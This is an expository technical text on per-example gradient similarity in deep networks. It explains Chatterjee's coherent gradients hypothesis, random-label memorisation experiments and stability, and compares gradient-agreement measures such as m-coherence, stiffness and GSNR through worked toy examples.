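# Per-example gradient similarity as a predictor of generalisation and memorisation in deep networks

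## Gradients, generalisation and memorisation: the background

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters gradually until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Each example pulls the parameters in a direction given by a vector called its gradient, and the gradients of two examples may point in similar, opposing or unrelated directions. Since about 2019, researchers have studied whether the degree of similarity explains why deep networks (networks with many layers) often do well on data they were not trained on, yet can also fit individual examples, including mislabelled ones, that share nothing useful with the rest.

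### What a step on one example does to another

For a network that sorts images into classes, a training example is an image with its label. A loss function measures the mismatch between the network's output and the label as a single number, which is near zero when the network gives the label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. With the example held fixed, the loss has a slope with respect to each of the network's parameters, which often number in the millions. The vector of these slopes is the per-example gradient, written g. A small move of the parameters along g raises the loss on that example as fast as possible, and a small move in the opposite direction lowers it.

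Gradient descent makes such downhill moves over and over, using an average over m examples:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

The learning rate η, a small positive number, sets the step size. In full-batch gradient descent, m covers the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, uses a small random batch at each step, or even a single example. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that training examples interact only through this average of gradients. They set aside batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales the signals from each image using the rest of the batch. So if a network picks up a pattern because many examples share it, the mechanism ought to be somewhere in that average.

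The effect of one example on another takes two lines to derive. Suppose a step uses example 1 alone, so that the parameters move by −ηg₁. For any small move d, the loss on example 2 changes by roughly g₂ · d, which is slope times distance, added up over all the parameters. Putting −ηg₁ in place of d gives

change in loss on example 2 ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂)

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) derive the formula in this form in *Stiffness* and use it to develop a way of studying generalisation. Most later work also relies on the formula.

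Suppose a network has two parameters, the loss gradients on examples 1 and 2 are g₁ = (3, 4) and g₂ = (4, 3), and the learning rate is η = 0.01. A gradient step on example 1 moves the parameters by (−0.03, −0.04). To first order, this lowers the loss on example 1 by 0.01 × (3×3 + 4×4) = 0.25 and the loss on example 2 by 0.01 × (3×4 + 4×3) = 0.24, although the step did not use example 2. If g₂ is instead (4, −3), at right angles to g₁, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the loss on example 2 does not change. If g₂ is (−4, −3), the dot product is −24 and the same step raises the loss on example 2 by 0.24.

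The dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. If g₂ = (0.4, 0.3), which points the same way as (4, 3) but is a tenth as long, the loss on example 2 falls by only 0.024. Examples that a network has already fitted well tend to have short gradients, so a small dot product can mean that the two gradients point in different directions, or only that the network has little left to learn from one of the examples.

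These figures are approximations, and *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) puts their error at the order of η². In *D³*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the next term as ½η² g₁ᵀH₂g₁, where H₂ is the curvature of the loss on example 2, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. In the worked example, where the loss falls by 0.24, a curvature of 1 in every direction would add back only 0.00125, but a curvature of 200 would add back 0.25, more than cancelling the fall. To first order, a step on example 1 changes the loss on example 2 exactly as much as a step on example 2 would change the loss on example 1, but the curvature term generally differs between the two cases. Xu and colleagues use that difference to decide the order in which a language model trains on its batches.

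*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the first-order part dominates for a single step or a short run of steps with a small learning rate. Over a whole training run, the gradients change as the parameters do, so two examples that agree early on may conflict later. One remedy is to add up the dot products during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, do this with a method called TracIn, which estimates how far a given training example lowered or raised the loss on a given test example. Its practical version computes gradients only at saved checkpoints, which may reduce accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

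With a batch, the loss on example 2 changes, to first order, by −η times the mean dot product between its gradient and the gradients in the batch. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) splits each batch update into per-example contributions but also keeps a term quadratic in the step, which makes the credit assigned to one example depend on the others in its batch.

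### The generalisation gap and memorisation

The derivation also holds when example 2 is an image that the network never trains on. The formula then measures how much a training step helps the network on unseen data.

The usual measure of generalisation is the generalisation gap, which is the loss or error on unseen data minus the loss or error on training data from the same source. In practice, researchers use a held-out test set as the unseen data. A small gap means that a network performs about as well on unseen data as on its training data, but it may perform poorly on both. For example, a freshly initialised ten-class network whose predictions are no better than chance is wrong about 90% of the time on both sets, so its gap is about zero.

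Memorisation here means fitting an example in a way that depends on that example being in the training set. A network trained on a photograph of a cat mislabelled "truck" may well answer "truck" when it sees the photograph again. The same network trained without the photograph would almost certainly answer "cat", so the first network had memorised the label. Removing a typical, correctly labelled cat makes little difference, because the network still learns the right answer from the other cats. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison between training with and without an example into a score for each example. The paper showed that the average score over the training set equals, in expectation and up to a negligible correction, the generalisation gap measured in error.

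Some of the older literature uses "memorisation" more loosely. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) uses it for whatever networks do when they train on pure noise.

### Networks that fit random labels

Networks usually have far more parameters than training examples. Researchers traditionally expected such models to memorise their training data and do badly on new data, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this expectation matches practice poorly. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The figures below are percentages from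 runs without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

| Network | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
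| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, fits both the real and the random labels perfectly. After training on real labels it classifies most new images correctly, but after training on random labels it can do no better than chance. If these single runs are taken as estimates, Feldman's result gives an average memorisation score of about 0.14 for the real labels and 0.90 for the random ones, so the network memorises something even when it generalises.

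Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, which suggests that the networks learned from the remaining signal while memorising the noise.

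Classical statistical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap by the capacity of a model class, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. A class too limited to fit random labels cannot match the training data by luck, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. But these networks can fit random labels, which makes the bounds too loose to be informative. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n examples with d input values each. For their cropped version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network.

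Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the capacity account fails even if gradient descent reaches only a modest subset of the functions that a network could in principle represent. If that subset were simple enough to guarantee a small gap between training and test error, the guarantee would hold for random labels too. Test error on random labels is about 90%, so training error would also have to be close to 90%, but in the experiment it was zero or nearly so. Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, does not explain the generalisation either. Random cropping of the images plus weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the generalisation was there without them.

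The two runs differ in their data. Arpit and colleagues found that the effect of this difference appears early in training. They trained a small network for one pass over the data, from 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each example. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and got others wrong nearly every time. Error rates varied much less between examples when the data was noise. Real examples seem to share patterns that the network learns quickly, and some examples seem to fit those patterns better than others.

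The puzzle is still open. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the popular answer, a built-in preference for simple solutions, lacks a theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual solution to good generalisation. Other researchers doubt that the explanation lies in the training method. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks its parameters uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data, and prove that it generalises when a much smaller network could explain the data. Each small solution corresponds to a vast volume of settings of the large network, far larger than the volume of settings that fit the training data but generalise badly. Nobody could run such a learner, and the bound is informative only when there are many examples relative to the sizes of the two networks. Still, the result means that generalisation does not strictly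 require gradient descent, so an account based on gradients can at most explain how generalisation comes about in networks as people actually train them.

### Stability

Generalisation can also be explained by the stability of the learning algorithm, without appealing to capacity. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example with another from the same source changes the trained model only a little. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, define a strict version called uniform stability, which requires that, for any two training sets that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two resulting models differ by at most some small ε on every possible example. They show that the expected generalisation gap is then at most ε.

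Suppose two models are trained on the same data, except that a fresh example replaces one of the old ones in the second model's training set. The fresh example is test data for the first model and training data for the second. If training is stable, the two models have nearly equal loss on it. Averaged over all such swaps, test loss and training loss must then be nearly equal too.

Uniform stability does not by itself solve the random-label puzzle. Zhang and colleagues object that it depends only on the algorithm and not on the labels, so it is the same for both runs. An algorithm that fits random labels perfectly is also not stable on them, because changing one label changes the model's answer on that image. A useful notion of stability would have to depend on the data.

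Per-example gradients depend on the data, including the labels. For a linear model with squared loss ½(y − w·x)² and parameters w initialised at zero, the initial gradient on an example with input x and label y is −yx. Two nearly identical images that both have the label +1 therefore have nearly identical gradients. Changing one label to −1 reverses that image's gradient, making the two gradients nearly opposite. Randomising labels can thus destroy the agreement between gradients without changing the network or the training algorithm.

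Chatterjee and Zielinski connect that agreement to stability through two extreme cases. If all the training gradients point the same way, removing one example has almost no effect, since the others still push the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. If all the gradients are at right angles to one another, no other example pushes the parameters in the removed example's direction, so its loss should not be expected to fall. In this second case the network fits each example separately, which is memorisation. Real datasets lie somewhere in between, and Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that summing the gradients itself biases training towards changes that help many examples at once.

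The argument is suggestive, but it concerns single steps and idealised cases, while networks train for many thousands of steps on data of mixed quality. It does not establish whether the alignment of per-example gradients predicts how well a trained network generalises, identifies the examples the network memorises, or helps in choosing training data.

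## How summing gradients favours patterns that examples share

A decision-tree algorithm sorts its training examples into smaller and smaller groups with similar features. If it finds no similarity, it eventually puts every example in its own group, which fits the training data perfectly but fails on new data. Chatterjee proposed that gradient descent behaves similarly, fitting examples through shared patterns where there are any and one by one where there are none. Gradient descent does this just by adding up gradients, without a tree algorithm's explicit search for similarity.

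### The coherent gradients hypothesis

Chatterjee set out the mechanism in four steps:

1. Similar examples have similar gradients, or at least gradients with some similar components.
2. The sum of the gradients is large in directions where they agree, and small where they are unrelated or cancel.
3. The parameters move in proportion to the sum, so they move furthest in the directions of agreement.
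4. Training therefore favours changes that help many examples at once over changes that help only one or a few.

Steps 2 to 4 are close to plain arithmetic. Step 1 is an assumption about networks and data.

Chatterjee's smallest illustration has two examples, a and b. Suppose there are two equally good ways to improve the fit on each, perhaps using separate parts of the network, and one of these ways is common to both examples. The gradient of a is then p + s and the gradient of b is q + s, where s is the shared component and p, q and s are at right angles to one another. The sum is p + q + 2s. If each component has length 1, the squared length of the sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so a step with learning rate η reduces the total loss by 6η to first order. The shared component accounts for two thirds of this reduction, although it makes up only half of the squared length of each example's own gradient.

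If b is missing from the training set, q disappears, but half of the push along s remains. With a hundred examples sharing s, losing one would weaken that push by only 1%. Directions that many examples support are called strong, and those that depend on one or a few are called weak. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) summarises the extended hypothesis as strong directions underpinning generalisation and weak ones promoting memorisation.

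The argument proceeds by induction over training steps. The starting parameters do not depend on the training data, so the initial mapping from examples to gradients does not either. A step along strong directions leaves the network nearly the same whichever single example is missing, so the next step starts from nearly the same network. Each step along a weak direction adds some dependence on individual examples. This reasoning is informal, but Chatterjee and Zielinski later turned it into a theorem about stability.

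### A toy problem with and without a shared feature

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the hypothesis with a linear model small enough to solve by hand. The model has six weights, all starting at zero. It predicts w·x, and its loss is ½(y − w·x)². The dataset comes in two versions, each with four training examples and one held-out example.

| Example | Input, "real" version | Input, "random" version | Label |
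|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 5 (held out) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) | −1 |

Each example has a private feature that is zero in all the others. The sixth feature is common to all five examples and always matches the label in the "real" version, but is always zero in the "random" version. In both versions, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) fit the training examples perfectly by memorisation, so the model has enough capacity to fit them without using the common feature.

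Take the "real" version first. Let a be the weight on each private feature seen in training (the four stay equal by symmetry) and c the weight on the common feature. Every training prediction misses its label by the same amount, r = 1 − a − c. The downhill direction is r × (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for example 1, r × (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) for example 2, and so on, because the minus signs in the inputs and labels cancel. The average over the four is

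r × (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1)

The common weight therefore grows four times as fast as each private weight, so c = 4a throughout training. Learning stops when a + c = 1, which gives a = 0.2 and c = 0.8. The held-out example's private feature never occurred in training, so its weight is still zero. The prediction is −0.8 and its label is −1, so the held-out loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02.

In the "random" version, the average is r × (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0). The private weights rise to 1, while the held-out prediction stays at 0 and the held-out loss at 0.5. Fitting is also slower. With a learning rate of 0.1, r shrinks by 2.5% per step, compared with 12.5% in the "real" version, so getting within 1% of the labels takes 182 steps instead of 35.

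If example 4 is left out of training, the same algebra gives c = 0.75 for the "real" model, which then predicts 0.75 on that example instead of 1. The "random" model's prediction drops from 1 to 0. With m training examples, the common weight ends at m/(m + 1), so the "real" model depends less on any single example as the training set grows.

A feature's contribution to the sum depends on how strongly it appears in each example as well as how many examples share it, so a shared feature does not always dominate. If the common feature were ±0.5 instead of ±1, four training examples would bring the held-out prediction only to −0.5, and it would take 16 to get back to −0.8.

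The linear case also has a standard explanation, which is that gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that sum is 0.8, compared with 4 for the memorising solution. Both explanations describe the same path, so we cannot use the toy problem to choose between them. Chatterjee and Zielinski prefer the gradient-based explanation because deep networks do not always end at a minimum-norm solution. They also point out that a smaller norm does not always mean better generalisation. In the toy problem, the weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) have a larger sum of squares, 1, but predict the held-out label exactly.

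### Amplification by depth

A four-to-one advantage is modest. To see what depth adds, Chatterjee and Zielinski replace each weight in the linear model with a product of two weights, u and w, one in each layer. They start all twelve weights at 0.01 and train on the "real" data with a learning rate of 0.1.

The slope of the loss with respect to u is now proportional to w, and the slope with respect to w is proportional to u, so when either weight grows, the other grows faster. Early on, r is close to 1, and each step multiplies the two weights on the common feature by about 1.1 and those on each private feature by about 1.025. By the end of training, the common pair has grown roughly a hundredfold, from 0.01 to almost 1. The private pairs grow at a quarter of that exponential rate, so they increase only by about the fourth root of 100, to roughly 0.03. Multiplying each pair gives a weight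 of about 0.999 on the common feature and 0.001 on each private one, and the held-out prediction is about −0.999. The gradients also become more alike during training. Their m-coherence, a count of how many examples each example's step helps, rises from 2.5 to nearly the maximum of 4, while in the linear model it stays at 2.5.

This effect is larger when the weights start small. If they all start at 0.3, they grow little before the model fits the data, so the split is about 0.84 to 0.16, barely better than without the second layer.

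### How a bad initialisation defeats the effect

In another example, Chatterjee and Zielinski let two hidden neurons compete. Neuron A receives only the five private features, so it can only memorise. Neuron B receives the same five features plus the common one. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The network then multiplies each sum by an output weight and adds the results.

When all the weights start at 0.01, B's output weight quickly outgrows A's. All four examples push B's weight on the common feature in the same direction, and that weight and B's output weight speed up each other's growth, so B's weights grow at more than twice the exponential rate of A's. Depth here favours B over A, but within B the weight on the common feature still grows only four times as much as the weight on each private feature. The held-out prediction is therefore about −0.80, no better than in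 the linear model.

Chatterjee and Zielinski then gave A a head start. With A's output weight starting at 0.1 or 0.2, B still overtook it, but with a large enough head start B never caught up and the model generalised poorly. Solving the equations for very small steps gives an idea of how gradual the failure is:

| Starting output weight of neuron A | Held-out prediction after training (label −1) |
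|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.03 |

All four models train on the same data and fit it perfectly, so the failure comes entirely from the starting weights. A large output weight on A makes the gradients of A's private weights large from the first step, so A fits the examples before B can grow.

Something similar happens in real networks. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) constructed starting points from which ordinary training fits the data well but generalises badly. Chatterjee suggests that such a starting point makes similar examples look different to the network, so that their gradients share little and the network fits each one separately, but leaves testing this explanation to future work. Even so, the result counts against any account in which some patterns in the data are simply easier than others, because changing the starting point does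 not change the patterns.

### After the easy examples are fitted

In the toy problem, every example has the same error at every step, but real training sets contain easy and hard examples. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) argues that the hypothesis therefore applies only at the very beginning of training. While the network gets most examples wrong, the many ordinary ones dominate the sum. Once it gets those right, their gradients shrink and a small set of hard examples dominates instead.

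Carbonnelle tested this on synthetic data with two classes of 15 clusters each, where noise made some examples resemble the opposite class more than their own. A network with one hidden layer trained on the whole dataset at each step. The total loss on these hard examples rose during the first steps, which suggests that fitting the easy examples was making the hard ones worse. By about the sixth of 400 steps, the hard examples accounted for as much of the loss as the easy ones. (Loss is only a rough guide to influence on the gradient, since the loss on a badly misclassified example can keep growing after its push on the network's output has levelled off.)

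At about the same point, individual neurons began to respond more to some clusters of a class and less to others. The trained network reached 96.1% test accuracy, while variants without this specialisation reached only 80% to 84%. So in this setting, much of the useful learning seems to have come after the phase the simple argument covers.

Carbonnelle's own explanation also relies on gradients reinforcing one another, but within single neurons. The network used ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative. An example that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to the gradient of that neuron's incoming weights. A cluster that activates the neuron strongly can therefore supply most of its gradient and outweigh the hard examples there, even if it could not do so across the whole network. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*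 (2026) describes a comparable case in which a group of unusual inputs were all displaced in the same direction. Their gradients reinforced one another, and two neurons came to fire on 88% and 75% of the group but on at most 1.5% of the other examples. The paper interprets this as specialisation to a group rather than memorisation of single points. Summing gradients can apparently favour a pattern that is not common in the whole dataset, provided that some neurons respond to little else.

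Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that the balance shifts, and argue that the network becomes less stable and starts to overfit as fewer examples dominate the average gradient. Chatterjee had seen the shift in a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after randomising some of the labels. With 25% or 50% label noise, the pristine examples at first contributed more to the fall in loss than the corrupt ones. After a few steps the corrupt examples contributed more, because the network had already fitted the pristine ones. When Chatterjee shuffled which examples counted as pristine or corrupt, the curves for the two groups' contributions no longer crossed.

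This explains why long training can lead to memorisation, but not how late training, driven by a minority of hard examples, could improve performance on new data, as it seems to in Carbonnelle's experiment. Chatterjee and Zielinski predict that with a small enough learning rate the generalisation gap cannot shrink as training goes on, since stability can only get worse. Their own toy problem contradicts this. In the "real" version, the gap (held-out loss minus training loss) starts at 0, rises to about 0.056 when the model is a little over halfway to fitting the labels, and then falls to 0.02. Worsening stability raises the upper limit on the gap, but the gap itself can still shrink. The private weights, which carry the dependence on individual examples, grow at every step, but so does the common weight, which keeps reducing the held-out loss after the training loss has little further to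 fall.

### Where the similarity comes from

Step 1 of the hypothesis is that similar examples have similar gradients. This is true by construction in the linear toy problem, because a linear model's gradient on an example is a multiple of the input. More generally, for a model with a single output, an example's loss gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters.

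In a deep network, the gradient of the output depends on all the parameters, which are random at first. Chatterjee expects the similarity between examples' gradients at that stage to be mostly superficial. Two images that differ in the brightness of a few pixels have similar gradients, but an image and a shifted copy of it may not. Training is then supposed to build on this to develop a notion of similarity that suits the task.

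In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) describe the effect of gradient similarity more exactly. They start from a formula by Domingos, which expresses a trained model's prediction as its initial prediction plus a contribution from each training example. Each contribution is summed over training and depends on the example's error and on the dot product between its output gradient and that of the new input. They extend the formula to stochastic gradient descent and other common optimisers, where it gives the expected prediction up to an error of order η, the learning rate. Inputs that are far apart as images can have similar gradients, and inputs that are close as images can have dissimilar ones. In their small experiments, examples with similar gradients were increasingly likely to share a class as training went on.

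That is the kind of change that Chatterjee's bootstrapping requires, but a formula of this type holds for random labels as well as real ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski raised this objection to Domingos's original version, which takes the path of training as given and so cannot explain why one path generalises and another does not. They admit that it is harder to explain why agreement grows during training than why it later declines. Their two-layer toy model shows one way agreement can grow, with weights whose gradients already agree across examples growing until they dominate the rest. The model has such weights from the start because the common feature is one of its inputs, whereas a network that classifies photographs has to build its common features from pixels.

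## Measures of similarity between per-example gradients

Testing the coherent gradients hypothesis on a real network requires a measure of how much the gradients of different examples agree. Researchers have proposed several, some originally for studying training speed. Nearly all combine the dot products between per-example gradients with the gradients' lengths, so they are closely related despite their different names.

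The toy problem makes the measures easy to compare. At the start of training, the negative gradients of the four "real" examples are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and so on, and those of the "random" examples are the same except that the last entry is 0. Reversing the sign of both vectors leaves their dot product unchanged, so the measures have the same values for the gradients themselves.

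### Coherence and gradient diversity

The simplest measure is the mean dot product between gradients over all pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself. It equals ‖ḡ‖², the squared length of the mean gradient ḡ. Multiplied by the learning rate, it gives the first-order decrease in training loss from one full-batch gradient descent step. It is 1.25 for the "real" set and 0.25 for the "random" set. These values depend on the scale of the loss, since doubling the loss doubles every gradient and quadruples the mean dot product.

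Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore divide by the mean squared length of the gradients:

α = ‖ḡ‖² / mean of ‖gᵢ‖²

The denominator times the learning rate is the average fall in loss if each example had its own step, so α is the fraction of that fall that a shared step achieves. It is 1.25/2 = 5/8 for the "real" set and 0.25/1 = 1/4 for the "random" one. It is 1 only if all the gradients are identical, and 0 if they sum to zero. If m gradients are at right angles to one another, α is 1/m whatever their lengths.

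Chatterjee (2020), in *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All*, multiplied α by the sample size to get m-coherence, which is 2.5 for the "real" set and 1 for the "random" one. In the "real" set, a step on one example lowers its own loss by the full amount and the loss on each of the other three by half as much, and 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. More generally, if all the gradients have the same length and c is the average cosine between different examples,

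m-coherence = 1 + (m − 1) × c

With 50,000 examples, an average cosine of 0.0008 gives an m-coherence of 41. Researchers usually take this to mean that each example helps 41 examples, but it could be the net result of each example slightly helping many thousands and slightly harming many thousands of others.

Gradient diversity is an older measure, from Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*:

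diversity = (sum of ‖gᵢ‖²) / ‖sum of gᵢ‖² = 1 / (m × α)

It is the reciprocal of m-coherence, so it is 0.4 for the "real" set and 1 for the "random" one. It exceeds 1 exactly when the dot products between different gradients sum to a negative number (*GIFT*, 2026).

Yin and colleagues studied how many examples a group of computers could usefully process at once. They showed that a batch makes about as much progress as the same number of single-example steps if it is no larger than roughly m times the diversity, a product equal to 1/α. (Chatterjee and Zielinski call this product "gradient diversity".) The limit is 1.6 for the "real" set and 4 for the "random" one. Agreement between gradients is a drawback for parallel training, even if it helps generalisation, because when the gradients are identical, a large batch only computes the same gradient repeatedly.

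### Stiffness, confusion and within-class alignment

Fort and colleagues measured stiffness by averaging over pairs of distinct examples. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine, which is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5 for the "real" set and 0 for the "random" set. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the dot product, which is 1 for the "real" set and 0 for the "random" set. They found the sign version clearer for comparing classes and the cosine version more useful within a class. They also computed stiffness between training and held-out examples.

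Gradient confusion depends on the worst pair rather than the average. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, define a bound ζ ≥ 0 such that

gᵢ · gⱼ ≥ −ζ for every pair of different examples

They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate gets closer to a minimum when ζ is small. In both toy sets the smallest possible ζ is 0, because no pair of gradients conflicts. Gradients at right angles are ideal for training speed, since no example's step undoes progress on another. But this is also the memorising case, so low confusion alone is not a sign of generalisation.

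Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, wanted to keep some information about gradient length and to compare examples of the same class. Their alignment measure is

Ω = (mean of gᵢ · gⱼ over pairs of different examples) / (mean of ‖gᵢ‖)²

Ω is computed for each class and then averaged over classes. When all the gradients have the same length, Ω equals the average cosine, so it is 0.5 for each class of the "real" set and 0 for each class of the "random" set.

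### Signal and noise in each parameter

All these measures use whole gradient vectors. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, instead define a gradient signal-to-noise ratio for each parameter:

GSNR = (mean of the parameter's gradient over examples)² / (variance of that gradient over examples)

In the "real" set, the gradient of the common weight is the same for every example, so its variance is zero and its GSNR is infinite. For a private weight, the four per-example gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1/4 and their variance is 3/16, which gives a GSNR of 1/3.

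The same ratio for the whole gradient is ρ = ‖ḡ‖² / V, where V is the sum of the variances of all the parameters. The mean squared length of the gradients equals ‖ḡ‖² + V, so

α = ρ / (1 + ρ)

For the "real" set, ρ = 1.25/0.75 = 5/3, and the formula gives 5/8 again. So α carries the same information as a signal-to-noise ratio for the whole network. Liu and colleagues instead report GSNR averaged over all parameters. This average gives every parameter equal weight, and a few parameters with very small variance can dominate it.

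The table below compares the measures on the two toy sets and on a third set, which is the "real" set with the label of example 4 flipped to reverse that example's gradient.

| Measure | "Real" set | "Random" set | "Real" set, one label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean dot product, different examples | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine stiffness | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign stiffness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest confusion bound ζ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
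| α | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| m-coherence | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient diversity | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ω, over all pairs | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GSNR, common weight | infinite | undefined (0/0) | 1/3 |
| GSNR, private weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With one label flipped, the gradients of the other three examples still agree as well as before, and the fourth gradient opposes them. Yet every average over pairs is the same as in the "random" set, where the examples have nothing in common. Of the whole-gradient measures, only confusion distinguishes the two cases.

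### Length, self-similarity and class

Suppose the gradient of example 4 in the "real" set shrinks to a tenth of its length because the network has nearly fitted that example. Cosine stiffness stays at 0.5, but the mean dot product between different examples falls from 1 to 0.55, m-coherence from 2.5 to 2.10, and Ω from 0.5 to 0.46. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that the cosine exaggerates the importance of tiny gradients. The cosine is also undefined when a gradient is zero. But α is reduced by differences in length even when gradients point in the same direction. The gradients (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 but an α of 0.8.

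This also means that α tends to fall as training proceeds, even if the gradients of the unfitted examples agree as much as before. For eight examples of the "real" kind, m-coherence is 4.5. If the network fits four of them completely, their gradients vanish and m-coherence drops to 2.5, although the cosine between the gradients of any two of the others is still 0.5.

α, m-coherence and diversity include each example's pairing with itself, so unrelated gradients have an m-coherence of 1 rather than 0. Subtracting 1 removes this contribution. Chatterjee and Zielinski prefer this to leaving out the self-pairs because real datasets contain near-duplicates, which raise the average in much the same way.

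Apart from the per-class versions of stiffness and Ω, the measures ignore class. In a large sample with ten equally common classes, about 90% of pairs combine examples from different classes, and with 1,000 such classes about 99.9% do. Strong agreement within classes may therefore hardly affect the average. Mehta and colleagues report that gradient diversity did not correlate with generalisation in their experiments. They point out that it ignores class and that it is most sensitive when gradients point in nearly opposite directions, which is rare in networks with many parameters. If mixing classes was the problem, m-coherence should have the same problem, because for a given sample size it ranks networks in exactly the reverse order of gradient diversity.

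### Prediction errors and the tangent kernel

A classifier has several outputs, but each example's gradient still splits into a prediction error and the derivatives of the outputs. Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, e is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row per class. The chain rule gives g = Jᵀe, so

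g₁ · g₂ = e₁ᵀ (J₁J₂ᵀ) e₂

The matrix in the middle, J₁J₂ᵀ, is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its entries are dot products between output gradients, so they depend on the images and the current parameters, while the labels enter only through e₁ and e₂. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) uses the same split to analyse several methods for tracing a prediction back to training examples.

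For the weights of the last layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is (e₁ · e₂) × (h₁ · h₂), where e is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label and h is the vector of activations that feeds into the layer. Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and truck, and h₁ · h₂ = 1 for every pair of images. An untrained network gives each class a probability of 1/3, so a correctly labelled cat has e = (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Once the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the other classes 0.01 each, the same image has e = (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01).

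| First example | Second example | Gradient dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Unfitted cat | Unfitted cat | 0.667 |
| Unfitted cat | Unfitted dog | −0.333 |
| Unfitted cat | Unfitted cat labelled "truck" | −0.333 |
| Unfitted cat | Fitted cat | 0.02 |
| Fitted cat | Cat labelled "truck", predicted 98% "cat" | −0.029 |

In the second and third rows, changing only the label changes the sign. In the fourth, the two gradients point in the same direction, but one is so short that the dot product is only 3% of the value in the first row. The mislabelled cat in the last row has a gradient 57 times as long as the fitted cat's. It contributes about 3,200 times as much to the mean squared length, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate α late in training. Cosine stiffness gives them no extra weight.

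The class mix can greatly affect α. In the same example, if each class makes up a third of the images, the gradients of the untrained network's last layer cancel exactly and α is 0, although the cosine between any two examples of the same class is 1.

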